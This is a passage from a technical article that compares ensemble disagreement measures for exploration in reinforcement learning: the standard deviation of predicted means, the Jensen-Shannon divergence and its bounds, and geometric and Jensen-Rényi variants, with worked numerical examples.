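$$\text{SD of the means} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

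The spread shrinks with data, as Pathak and colleagues argued, but at any given number of visits it is proportional to the noise. A die roll has a standard deviation of 1.71, so the SD of the means is about 0.17 after 100 rolls and 0.017 after 10,000. An outcome with a tenth of the noise reaches 0.017 after 100 visits. A noisy state that the agent has visited often can therefore score higher than a less noisy one it has rarely visited.

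The leak is far milder than the noisy-TV trap. Over 10,000 rolls, an agent rewarded for squared error collects about 2.9 per roll, or 29,000 in total. An agent rewarded for the variance of the members' predicted means collects less than 30 from the same rolls, because that variance falls as 1/*n*. The spread also reflects real ignorance, since the average of 100 noisy outcomes is a less accurate estimate of the true mean than the average of 100 less noisy ones. It is a poor signal for exploration because it takes so many visits to remove.

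### When the members share their data

If every member trains on the same *n* outcomes, perfect training would make them all predict the average of those outcomes, so the SD of their means in that state would be zero. That average still differs from the true mean by about σ/√*n*, but the SD doesn't include this error because every member shares it.

The noise can still make the members disagree, because a network that learns in small steps never settles exactly on the average. If each step moves a prediction 1% of the way towards the latest outcome, the prediction keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 7% of σ, however many outcomes the agent has recorded. Members that see the data in different orders fluctuate differently. Smaller steps towards the end of training reduce this effect.

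Members may also differ in how an outcome at one state affects their predictions at neighbouring states. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) separates two sources of variation between networks with different random initial weights: the function each network computes before training, and its *kernel*, which describes how learning from one input changes the prediction at another. The kernel multiplies the training outcomes, including their noise, so two members with different kernels can learn from the same unlucky outcome and still make different predictions at nearby states.

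When members train on the same data, their standard deviation does not measure the error they share, which is also epistemic uncertainty. After four rolls of the die, the average is typically off by 0.85, yet members that share the four rolls may agree almost perfectly. Adding members does not reduce this shared error. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that averaging over *M* training runs on the same data divides the variance from random training by *M* but does not reduce the variance from the data.

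*Position* measures the gap on a one-dimensional problem whose noise grows from left to right. It compares an ensemble of ten networks, all trained on one dataset, to 200 reference networks, trained on 20 fresh datasets with ten random starts each. The ensemble underestimated the full variance, as did bootstrapped ensembles in further experiments.

The same reward formula can therefore measure different things in different agents. Pathak and colleagues resample the data. Sekar and colleagues call Plan2Explore's ensemble a bootstrap ensemble, but attribute the differences between members to random initialization and data order. Joseph and colleagues describe their ensemble training as identical to Plan2Explore's, and they give every member the same data. The σ/√*n* leak applies in full only to the agents that resample.

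### What the means leave out

Two members can predict the same mean but disagree about the noise. Suppose both predict that a thrown ball will land at 0 metres, one with a predicted noise of 0.1 and the other with 2. A landing at 1.5 metres would almost rule out the first member, so a throw would be informative, but the SD of the means is zero. Members that output only a mean cannot express this disagreement.

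The measure also doesn't register differences in the shape of the predicted distributions when their means are the same. If the ball hits a post, one member might predict that it bounces one metre to the left or one metre to the right with equal probability, while another predicts a normal distribution centred on the post with a standard deviation of one metre. The two predictions have the same mean and the same variance. A few throws would show which is right, but an agent that explores by the SD of the means has no reason to make them.

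The SD is easy to compute, however. It takes one prediction from each member and a little arithmetic, with no need to estimate the entropy of a mixture. The members do not have to learn σ, so they can train on squared error instead of the likelihood loss, which tends to give too little weight to regions that a network already fits badly. The SD also has the same units as the predictions. If a robot's models disagree by 3 centimetres about where its gripper will end up, an engineer can judge whether that is too much for the task.

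The SD also has no upper limit. Once the members' distributions barely overlap, moving them further apart adds almost no information about which one is right, but the SD keeps growing, so an agent can still distinguish a disagreement of one metre from one of ten. This also means that one member that extrapolates wildly can dominate the reward. Joseph and colleagues standardise their rewards with a running mean and standard deviation, which controls the scale but loses the physical units.

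## The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the members' predictions

The SD of the means compares only the centres of the members' predictions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the whole distributions, so it also registers disagreement about the noise or the shape. To compute it for a state and an action, average the predicted distributions to get the mixture $\bar p$, find the Kullback-Leibler divergence from each member to the mixture, and average those divergences:

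$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac1M\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p).$$

Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference splits this into two integrals:

$$\frac1M\sum_i\int p_i\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p}\,dy = \frac1M\sum_i\int p_i\log p_i\,dy-\int\Big(\frac1M\sum_i p_i\Big)\log\bar p\,dy.$$

The expression in brackets is the mixture itself, so the right-hand side is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_i H(p_i),$$

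the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the members. This is the epistemic part of the entropy split.

Subtracting the members' own entropy is essential. An earlier version of *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) used the cross-entropies between pairs of members instead of the JSD. The cross-entropy of two identical predictions is their entropy, so two members that agree perfectly about a fair die would score 1.79 nats. The later version uses the JSD because the signal must be small when the models are close to each other.

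### Why the JSD equals the expected information gain

*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) justifies using the JSD in exploration by showing that it equals the expected information gain. Caron and colleagues derive the same identity. The proof is short for an ensemble of *M* members.

Suppose each member has a probability of 1/*M* of being the right model. After the agent observes an outcome *y*, Bayes' rule changes the probability of member *i* to

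$$w_i(y) = \frac{p_i(y)}{M\,\bar p(y)}.$$

The information gained is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the new probabilities to the old ones:

$$\mathrm{IG}(y) = \sum_i w_i(y)\log\frac{w_i(y)}{1/M} = \sum_i w_i(y)\log\frac{p_i(y)}{\bar p(y)}.$$

The agent doesn't know *y* in advance, so it averages over the outcomes that the mixture predicts. The factor $\bar p(y)$ cancels the one in the denominator of $w_i(y)$, leaving

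$$\int\bar p(y)\,\mathrm{IG}(y)\,dy = \frac1M\sum_i\int p_i(y)\log\frac{p_i(y)}{\bar p(y)}\,dy = \mathrm{JSD}.$$

The proof assumes that only the outcome, and not the choice of action, tells the agent which member is right.

For example, suppose two members predict means of 0 and 2, both with a noise of 1. An outcome of 1 is equally likely under both, so the agent learns nothing from observing it. An outcome of −1 is 55 times as likely under the first member, and observing it yields 0.60 nats of information. The average gain over all outcomes is 0.337 nats, which is the JSD. Caron and colleagues point out that an agent can know the gain from a particular outcome only after observing it, whereas a planner can use the average before acting because it depends only on predictions.

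The identity is exact for the uncertainty about which of the *M* members is right. It describes the agent's uncertainty about the world only if the members are samples from the *posterior*, the distribution over possible models given the data so far. Shyam and colleagues approximate the posterior with separately trained networks and weight them equally, assuming that all of them fit the data equally well. The average over outcomes also uses the ensemble's own forecast, so the actual gain can be quite different if the truth lies outside what any member predicts.

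The identity also applies to only one observation at a time. When an agent adds up the JSD along a planned path, it ignores that early observations will make later ones less informative. Shyam and colleagues saw this effect in a simple chain of states, where their agent planned to loop between pairs of uncertain states instead of visiting many different ones.

Caron and colleagues prove that the information gain from a transition tends to zero as data accumulate, if the prior does not rule out the truth and some technical conditions hold. An intrinsic reward based on it therefore fades once there is nothing left to learn. For Gaussian processes, a type of model with an exact posterior, they show that the gain after *n* observations shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$, where *d* is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the true function is. If α is 2, a tenfold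 reduction takes 1,000 times as much data with two input dimensions and 10 million times as much with ten. These proofs assume exact Bayesian updating, which an ensemble of networks only approximates.

### Between zero and log *M*

The JSD is never negative, because no Kullback-Leibler divergence is. It is zero only when all members make the same prediction. It also has an upper limit. Each member contributes 1/*M* of the mixture, so $\bar p(y)\ge p_i(y)/M$ for every outcome. The ratio $p_i/\bar p$ is then at most *M*, and the average of its logarithm is at most log *M*:

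$$0\le\mathrm{JSD}\le\log M.$$

The limit is 0.693 nats for two members, 1.609 for five and 3.466 for the 32 that Shyam and colleagues used in their robot simulations. It makes sense as a limit on information gain, since an observation can at most identify which of the *M* members is right. The JSD reaches this limit only when no two members' predictions overlap.

Unlike the SD of the means, the JSD does not depend on units. Switching a position from metres to millimetres divides $p_i$ and $\bar p$ by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Any other transformation that can be undone also leaves the JSD unchanged. In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators* (Berry and Meger, 2023), the ensemble members predict normal distributions, which a shared transformation turns into more complicated ones. Because this transformation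 does not change how much the members disagree, Berry and Meger measure the disagreement between the normal distributions, where the mathematics is easier.

The JSD approaches its limit quickly when the state has many dimensions. If two members have equal noise, their JSD depends only on the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Suppose the means differ by half a standard deviation in each of 64 independent dimensions. No single dimension shows much disagreement, but the total distance is 0.5 × √64 = 4 standard deviations, and the JSD is 0.633 nats out of a maximum of 0.693.

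### When the members nearly agree

For normal predictions that are close together, a simple formula shows what the JSD responds to. The derivation starts from an identity that holds for any distribution *q*:

$$\frac1M\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{JSD}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

To check it, write $\log(p_i/q)$ as $\log(p_i/\bar p)+\log(\bar p/q)$ and average over the members. Now let *q* be the normal distribution with the members' average mean $\bar\mu$ and average noise σ. The divergence from one normal distribution to another is

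$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q) = \log\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_i}+\frac{\sigma_i^2+(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12.$$

If $\sigma_i=\sigma+\delta_i$ with $\delta_i$ small, the logarithm is about $-\delta_i/\sigma+\delta_i^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and $\sigma_i^2/(2\sigma^2)$ is $\tfrac12+\delta_i/\sigma+\delta_i^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The $\delta_i/\sigma$ terms cancel, and so do the halves, leaving $(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)+\delta_i^2/\sigma^2$.

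The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$ is negligible when the members are close. The individual deviations from *q* mostly cancel in the average, so the mixture is much closer to *q* than the members are. If every disagreement halves, this term falls to about a sixteenth while the others fall to a quarter. Averaging over the members gives

$$\mathrm{JSD}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)}{\sigma^2},$$

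where Var(μ) is the variance of the predicted means and Var(σ) is the variance of the predicted noises.

The divergence measures the members' disagreement about the mean relative to the noise, as well as their disagreement about the noise itself. If the SD of the means is 0.1, it contributes 0.02 nats where the noise is 0.5 but only 0.0002 nats where the noise is 5. If the SD of the predicted noises is 10% of their average, it contributes 0.01 nats, even when all the members predict the same mean. An SD of the means equal to 14% of the noise contributes the same amount. Contributions from independent dimensions add up.

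The approximation is good when the members' predictions overlap heavily. For two members with a noise of 1 and means 1 apart, it gives 0.125 nats, close to the true value of 0.111. With means 4 apart, it gives 2 nats, which is far above the limit of 0.693.

### The entropy of a mixture

An agent also needs the JSD when the members disagree strongly, and it can then be hard to compute. The average entropy of the members is easy, since each normal distribution's entropy follows directly from its noise. But the entropy of the mixture has no closed form, because it involves the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. If the possible outcomes can be listed, the entropy is an ordinary sum, and if the outcome is a single number, a computer can approximate the integral on a fine grid. In ten dimensions, however, a grid with 100 points per dimension has 10²⁰ points, which is too many to evaluate.

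*Monte Carlo sampling* replaces the grid with random draws. The version Berry and Meger describe draws *K* outcomes from the mixture, averages $-\log\bar p(y_k)$ to estimate the mixture's entropy, and subtracts the average of the members' known entropies. The estimate is right on average but noisy. For two members with a noise of 1 and means 1 apart, the true divergence is 0.111, and the averaged values have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The typical error is therefore 0.07 after 100 draws, and reducing it to 0.007 takes 10,000 draws.

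The error grows with the number of dimensions. For roughly normal predictions in *d* dimensions, the standard deviation is about √(*d*/2). Berry and Meger's largest problem, a simulated humanoid robot, has 257 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 11. With the 1,000 draws they used, the typical error is about 0.36 nats, while the divergence between their five members can only range from 0 to 1.61 nats.

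Averaging $\log(p_i(y)/\bar p(y))$ instead, where *i* is the member that produced the draw, estimates the same JSD and avoids much of this error because the two logarithms fluctuate together. If all the members agree, every term is exactly zero. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, still consider sampling too slow for controlling vehicles and wheeled robots in real time.

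### Bounds that need no sampling

*Moment matching* replaces the mixture with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. No distribution with that variance has a larger entropy, so the result is an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{JSD}\le\frac12\log\!\Big(\frac1M\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\mathrm{Var}(\mu)\Big)-\frac1M\sum_i\log\sigma_i.$$

When the members predict equal noise, this formula becomes the bound that Jeong and colleagues used to justify the variance of the means. The formula exceeds the JSD by exactly $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$, where *q* is the matched normal distribution, so it is accurate only while the mixture is close to normal. It overestimates the JSD when the mixture has separate peaks, or when the members predict the same mean but very different noises. It also has no upper limit. Caron and colleagues use the multivariate version with Gaussian processes, where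 it is exact because the averaged prediction is normal.

Berry and Meger avoid the mixture altogether by comparing the members in pairs. For a chosen measure of distance *D* between two distributions, they compute

$$\hat I = -\frac1M\sum_i\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_j e^{-D(p_i,\,p_j)}\Big).$$

The exponential is 1 when two members make the same prediction and close to 0 when their predictions are far apart, so the inner average is roughly the fraction of the ensemble that agrees with member *i*. The score ranges from 0, when all members agree and the fraction is 1, to log *M*, when no two members agree and the fraction is 1/*M*. This is the same range as the JSD, and it holds for any choice of distance.

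Two distances turn the score into a bound, as earlier work on mixture entropy had shown. The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives an upper bound on the JSD. The *Bhattacharyya distance*, which measures how little two distributions overlap, gives a lower bound. For two normal distributions of a single number, it is

$$D_B = \frac{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{4(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)}+\frac12\log\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}{2\sigma_i\sigma_j}.$$

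The bounds are not tight. As the disagreement shrinks, the upper bound approaches twice the JSD and the lower bound half of it. A constant factor does not affect an agent that only ranks states, and Berry and Meger report that the ranking was preserved in their experiments. As with any pairwise measure, the number of comparisons grows quickly with *M*. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, five members need 20 comparisons and 32 members need 992. The Bhattacharyya distance is symmetric, so it needs half as many.

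Berry and Meger tested the bounds by using them to select a model's training data from recorded robot movements. They started with 200 examples and added ten in each of 100 rounds. On the humanoid, the final prediction error was 3.40 with the upper bound and 3.37 with the lower one, compared with 6.59 for random choice and 10.71 for Monte Carlo sampling. The comparison was not quite fair to sampling, which was so slow on this problem that it was limited to 100 candidates, while the pairwise methods considered 10,000. On a simpler hopping robot, sampling matched the pairwise bounds once it had enough draws, but never beat them. On a four-legged robot, no method did much better than random choice. So the bounds mainly save time, and Berry and Meger measured them as up to 100 times faster.

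### A geometric average in place of the mixture

Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, change how two predictions are averaged. The ordinary average of two normal distributions is a mixture, but their geometric average, rescaled so that its total probability is 1, is another normal distribution. For a single number, its noise $\sigma_{ef}$ and mean $\mu_{ef}$ follow from

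$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{ef}^2} = \frac12\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_e^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_f^2}\Big),\qquad \mu_{ef} = \frac{\sigma_{ef}^2}{2}\Big(\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}+\frac{\mu_f}{\sigma_f^2}\Big).$$

The *geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence* of the pair is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the two members to this normal distribution. It has a closed formula. The MACURA algorithm averages this divergence over all pairs of members.

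Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that this geometric variant loses some of the JSD's properties. One is the upper limit. For two members with equal noise variance σ², the variant is Δ²/(8σ²), where Δ is the distance between their means, so it grows without limit as the means move apart. For more members with equal noise, it is proportional to the variance of the means divided by the noise variance.

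It is also very sensitive to disagreement about the noise. If two members predict the same mean but noise standard deviations of 1 and 10, the geometric average has a standard deviation of only 1.4, because it is weighted towards the more confident member. Typical outcomes from the other member's prediction are then extremely unlikely under the average, so the score is 11.4 nats.

These flaws matter little for MACURA, which stops an imagined sequence at the first step where the disagreement isn't below a threshold, so scores of 0.6 and 11 can lead to the same decision. But an exploring agent that maximises the score would be drawn to the few states with enormous values.

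### The Jensen-Rényi divergence

Shyam and colleagues keep the mixture but change the definition of entropy. The *Rényi entropy* of order α is

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\int p(y)^\alpha\,dy,$$

which approaches the ordinary (Shannon) entropy as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it is $-\log\int p(y)^2\,dy$. For outcomes that one can list, the corresponding sum is the probability that two independent draws are the same. The square of a mixture is a sum of products of pairs of members, and the product of two normal distributions has a known integral. The logarithm now stands outside the integral, so the difficulty disappears.

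The *Jensen-Rényi divergence* (JRD) is the Rényi entropy of the mixture minus the average Rényi entropy of the members. Suppose member *i* predicts a mean vector $\mu_i$ in *d* dimensions, with a noise covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ whose determinant is $|\Sigma_i|$. Then

$$\mathrm{JRD} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\Big)-\frac1M\sum_i\frac{\log|\Sigma_i|}{2}-\frac{d\log 2}{2},$$

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j|}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\mu_i-\mu_j)^{\top}(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\Big).$$

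The number $G_{ij}$ measures how much two predictions overlap, and the sum includes each member's overlap with itself. For two members that predict a single number with equal noise σ and means Δ apart, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{JRD} = -\log\!\Big[\tfrac12\big(1+e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}\big)\Big].$$

Roboticists have also adopted the formula. Kim and colleagues use it to send their robots to unfamiliar states during training. When they deploy the trained robot, they switch to the variance of outcomes sampled from all the members. This combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which suits a robot that has to avoid unpredictable motion whatever its cause. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses the formula with ensembles of five or ten members to measure epistemic uncertainty.

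The table compares the approximations, in nats, for two members that predict a single number. The JSD column comes from numerical integration.

| Two members | JSD | Moment matching | Pairwise, upper bound | Pairwise, lower bound | Geometric | Jensen-Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means 1 apart, both noises 1 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.219 | 0.061 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| Means 2 apart, both noises 1 | 0.337 | 0.347 | 0.566 | 0.219 | 0.500 | 0.380 |
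| Means 4 apart, both noises 1 | 0.633 | 0.805 | 0.693 | 0.566 | 2.000 | 0.675 |
| Same mean, noises 1 and 2 | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.235 | 0.054 | 0.170 | 0.023 |
| Same mean, noises 1 and 10 | 0.433 | 0.810 | 0.617 | 0.325 | 11.442 | −0.088 |

### Is the Jensen-Rényi divergence equivalent to the JSD?

Shyam and colleagues call the JRD "functionally equivalent" to the JSD. Their proof about information gain covers only the JSD, so the claimed equivalence needs checking.

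For two members with equal noise, both measures depend only on Δ/σ. They are approximately Δ²/(8σ²) when Δ/σ is small and approach log 2 when it is large. They always rank states in the same order, and their values are also close in the first three rows of the table.

With more members, the JSD and the JRD can rank two cases differently even if the noise is equal. Suppose seven members form groups whose predictions are far apart. If they split into groups of four and three, the JSD is 0.683 nats and the JRD is 0.673. If they split into groups of five, one and one, the JSD rises to 0.796 but the JRD falls to 0.596. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to the largest group, so the JRD responds less to single members whose predictions differ from the rest.

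A larger difference appears when the members disagree about the noise. Expanding the formula for small disagreements gives

$$\mathrm{JRD}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)}{4\sigma^2}.$$

The term for the means is the same as in the JSD, but disagreement about the noise has only a quarter of the weight.

The JRD fails as a measure of disagreement when the members differ greatly about the noise, because it can be negative. With equal means and noises of 1 and 10, it is about −0.09, although the members make very different predictions and the JSD is 0.43. An agent that maximises the JRD would prefer a state where the members agree completely to this one, because complete agreement gives a JRD of zero.

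The negative value is possible because, unlike Shannon entropy, Rényi entropy of order 2 can be lower for a mixture than the average for its parts. It depends on the integral of the squared density, which the tall peak of the narrower prediction dominates. The mixture's entropy can therefore exceed the narrower prediction's by at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, however wide the other prediction is. The average entropy has no such limit, because it grows with the logarithm of the wider prediction's noise. When the means are equal, the JRD peaks at 0.04 nats where one noise is about three times the other, and turns negative when the ratio passes six.

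The JRD can also be negative at ratios well below six, because small differences accumulate over dimensions. If a state has ten dimensions and one member predicts 50% more noise than the other in each, the JRD is −0.82. The two measures are therefore equivalent only in special cases. The JRD is least reliable when the members disagree about the noise, and capturing that disagreement is one of the main reasons for preferring the JSD to the SD of the means.

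### Rescaling the predicted noise

In practice, Shyam and colleagues did not apply the formula to the noise that their networks predicted. They first rescaled each predicted variance:

$$\hat\Sigma_i = \Sigma_U-\lambda(\Sigma_U-\Sigma_i),$$

where $\Sigma_U$ is the largest variance that the networks may predict and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the variances stay as they are. With λ = 0, every member gets the same variance $\Sigma_U$ in every state. Shyam and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in all their continuous environments.

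They did this because they worried about environments with no randomness, where the correct predicted noise is zero and the members approach it at different speeds. The JSD and the JRD depend only on ratios, so they treat noises of 0.001 and 0.002 like noises of 1 and 2. They also treat means 0.004 apart as a large disagreement if the predicted noise is 0.001. An agent could spend its time getting the members to match one another's tiny variances, which would hardly improve its predictions. Shyam and colleagues also recognised that ignoring the variance in a noisy environment could lead to poor exploration, so they introduced λ to let the designer choose between counting the variance and ignoring it, according to how noisy the environment is.

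With a value of 0.1, the predicted variance has little effect. The rescaled variance is 90% of $\Sigma_U$ plus 10% of the prediction, so it lies between $0.9\Sigma_U$ and $\Sigma_U$. The largest rescaled standard deviation is therefore only about 5% above the smallest.

For example, two members might predict means 0.5 apart in each of two states, with the largest allowed variance set to 1. In the quiet state, both members predict noise with an SD of 0.1, and in the noisy state, both predict noise with an SD of 1. Without rescaling, the JRD is 0.691 in the quiet state and 0.031 in the noisy one, so it is 22 times as large in the quiet state. Rescaling with λ = 0.1 changes the values to 0.034 and 0.031. The rescaled JRD is therefore nearly equal in the two states, much like the SD of the means, which is 0.25 in both.

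Rescaling also removes nearly all disagreement about the predicted noise, so the measure barely responds to it and the negative values shrink. If the largest allowed noise is 10, members with equal means and noises of 1 and 10 now score 0.0002 instead of −0.09. In the ten-dimensional case, the largest difference in variance that rescaling allows gives about −0.01.

So λ = 0.1 makes the noise terms nearly constant, and the score depends mostly on how far apart the means are. Unlike the SD of the means, the score levels off at about log *M*, but only when the distance between the means is several times the largest allowed noise. The results of Shyam and colleagues in continuous environments are therefore weak evidence about the JSD itself. In their discrete environments, where the entropy of the mixture is an ordinary sum, they used the actual JSD.

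## Why the two measures can point to different regions

An agent may have visited a region with noisy outcomes many times and a region with almost repeatable outcomes only a few times. The SD of the ensemble's predicted means can be higher in the noisy region while the JSD is higher in the quiet one. Two agents with the same ensemble would then go to different regions if one maximised SD and the other maximised JSD. A small numerical map shows how this happens.

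The map depends on several simplifying assumptions. The outcome is a single number with normally distributed noise. Each region is one state and action, and what the members learn in one region doesn't affect their predictions in another. Each member trains on its own bootstrap resample and fits the mean and noise of that resample exactly. (Members that shared all their data would barely disagree in any region they had visited, so the formulas below would not apply.) The ensemble is also large. With five members, the SD would be about 11% lower and the JSD about 20% lower in both visited regions, so the order of the regions would not change.

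### A noisy region and a quiet one

After *n* visits, the SD of the means is about σ/√*n*, as derived earlier. The members' predicted noises also differ, because each resample has a slightly different spread. A standard deviation estimated from *n* normal outcomes is typically off by σ/√(2*n*), so Var(σ)/σ² is about 1/(2*n*). Putting both variances into the small-disagreement formula for the JSD gives

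$$\mathrm{JSD}\approx\frac{\sigma^2/n}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\sigma^2/(2n)}{\sigma^2}=\frac1{2n}+\frac1{2n}=\frac1n.$$

The noise cancels in the JSD, which therefore depends only on the number of visits, while the SD of the means also depends on the noise.

Suppose the noisy region has σ = 1 and the agent has visited it 100 times, while the quiet region has σ = 0.05 and 25 visits. The SD of the means is ten times as high in the noisy region (0.1 versus 0.01), but the JSD is four times as high in the quiet one (0.04 versus 0.01 nats).

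The two agents would also stay in their first region for very different lengths of time. An agent that maximises the SD would make another 9,900 visits to the noisy region before the SD there fell to 0.01 and the agent switched to the quiet region. An agent that maximises the JSD would start in the quiet region and need only 75 visits before the JSD was equal in the two regions.

In this setting, the JSD acts like a count-based exploration bonus. Its 1/*n* form matches η/*N*(*s*,*a*), which Caron and colleagues give as a typical bonus of this kind, where *N* is the number of visits. They also cite a 2016 result by Bellemare and others that a count-based bonus can be interpreted as the information gain of an agent that keeps a statistical model of its observations. Unlike a direct count, an ensemble can produce such a score even when no state ever recurs exactly.

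### Three more regions

Two of the other regions on the map are unvisited. In each, five members predict a noise of 0.05, and their means are evenly spaced over a range of 1 in the narrow region and 3 in the wide one. In the last region, which is nearly deterministic, two members predict the same mean, but one predicts a noise of 0.001 and the other 0.002.

| Region | SD of the means | JSD (nats) |
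|---|---|---|
| Unvisited, wide | 1.06 | 1.61 |
| Unvisited, narrow | 0.35 | 1.58 |
| Noisy, 100 visits | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Quiet, 25 visits | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Nearly deterministic | 0 | 0.09 |

Both measures put the unvisited regions on top, but the order of the other three is exactly reversed.

In the unvisited regions, the JSD is close to its ceiling, which is log 5, or 1.61 nats, for five members. Neighbouring means in the narrow region are 0.25 apart, five times the noise, so a single outcome is almost always enough to identify the right member. Tripling the distances triples the SD but can add only 0.03 nats to the JSD, so an agent guided by the JSD is almost indifferent between the two regions.

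This matters most at the start of exploration, when nearly everything is unvisited. When the state has many dimensions, even modest disagreements in each one bring the JSD close to its ceiling, so many states score almost the same. The agent's choice may then depend on errors in estimating the JSD. The typical sampling error in Berry and Meger's humanoid problem, 0.36 nats, is more than ten times the difference in JSD between the two unvisited regions here.

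The SD can fail in unvisited places too. Suppose the members have no training data from a region with noise 0.05, but extrapolate to it well enough that the SD of their means is only 0.05. With five evenly spaced means, the JSD is 0.34 nats, far above the 0.01 nats in the noisy region. But the SD is half that of the noisy region, so an agent that maximises the SD would make 300 more visits to the noisy region before trying the new one.

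### Disagreement without any spread in the means

In the nearly deterministic region, the JSD is 0.093 nats (at most 0.112 by moment matching), the same as for noises of 1 and 2. An agent that maximises the JSD would visit this region before either the noisy or the quiet one, but it would learn only whether an outcome varies by one millimetre or two, which would not change any predicted position.

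In the idealised map this detour is brief because a JSD of 0.093 corresponds to only about 11 visits. Real networks may take much longer to agree on such small variances. Shyam and colleagues rescaled the predicted noise for this reason, but strong rescaling also removes the division by noise that makes the quiet region score higher than the noisy one.

Disagreement about the shape of a distribution is a better reason to use the JSD. In the earlier example of a ball hitting a post, the members disagree only about whether the outcome has two peaks or one, and the JSD is about 0.4 nats if each of the two peaks has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Unlike a difference between one and two millimetres, this disagreement could matter to a robot deciding where to stand.

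*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) addresses such cases with ensembles whose members can each predict several peaks. Each member is a *mixture density network*, which outputs a weighted sum of normal distributions, so even a single member's entropy has no closed formula. The paper's score is a lower bound on the entropy of the whole mixture minus an upper bound on the average entropy of the members, so it can never exceed the true mutual information. It can be too low, though, and gives −0.15 nats per dimension instead of zero when all members predict the same normal distribution. On three benchmarks with several distinct possible outcomes, choosing data by this score matched or beat every alternative tested, including variance.

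### Yes/no outcomes

The two measures can point to different regions even when the members do not predict noise separately. For a yes/no event with probability *p*, the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), so the noise is largest at *p* = 0.5 and approaches zero as *p* nears 0 or 1.

Suppose a robot can try two grips. Two ensemble members predict success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for the first grip, and 0.01 and 0.11 for the second. The SD of the predicted probabilities is 0.1 for the first grip and 0.05 for the second, but the JSD is 0.020 nats for the first and 0.026 for the second.

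On average, a trial of the second grip yields slightly more information than a trial of the first, even though the second grip rarely succeeds. A success with it would be strong evidence, because that result is 11 times as likely under the member that predicts 0.11 as under the one that predicts 0.01. With the first grip, either result favours one member by a factor of only 1.5.

### When the rankings agree

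If every region has the same noise σ, and the ensemble members all predict σ correctly and differ only slightly in their means μ, then the JSD is approximately Var(μ)/(2σ²). Since σ is constant, the JSD and the standard deviation of the means rank the regions in the same order. In the map of visited regions, equal noise would make both scores depend only on the number of visits and fall as visits increase.

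If an ensemble has only two members and both predict the same noise σ in every region, the SD and the JSD rank regions the same way, even when the members disagree strongly. The SD is half the distance between their means, and the JSD always increases with that distance, although its differences between regions become tiny near its upper bound of log 2.

With more members or several dimensions, equal noise no longer guarantees agreement once the means are far apart, as the earlier examples of an outlier and of unevenly divided variance showed. For several dimensions, Jeong and colleagues do prove a useful one-sided guarantee. If the variances along independent directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

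$$\sum_i\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{\sigma^2}\Big)\ge\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Their upper bound on the information gain is half of the left-hand side, so a large trace always means a large bound. They also point out that when all members predict the same noise, the variance and the JSD are zero in exactly the same states.

The two rankings agree if an agent assumes equal noise everywhere, even where the noise actually varies. Joseph and colleagues make this assumption by using a single noise estimate, which pools the errors of the ensemble's average prediction over all states. For the 125 visits on the map, the estimate would be a variance of about 0.80. With that value, the information-gain formula ½ log(1 + Var(μ)/σ²) gives 0.0062 nats in the noisy region and 0.00006 in the quiet one, so it ranks the regions as the SD does.

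### The right measure depends on the loss

Whether an agent should prefer the less noisy region depends on what the agent is meant to predict well, so the JSD is not necessarily the better guide just because it uses more of each prediction. *Quick and Accurate Affordance Learning* (2024) expected the JSD to give the most precise measurements of epistemic uncertainty, and tested this in a simulation with fog.

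*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) starts from the decision that a prediction has to support. Let ℓ(*a*, *y*) be the loss from choosing *a* when the outcome turns out to be *y*. The uncertainty in a distribution *p* is then the lowest loss that the agent can expect:

$$h(p)=\min_a\,\mathbb{E}_p[\ell(a,y)].$$

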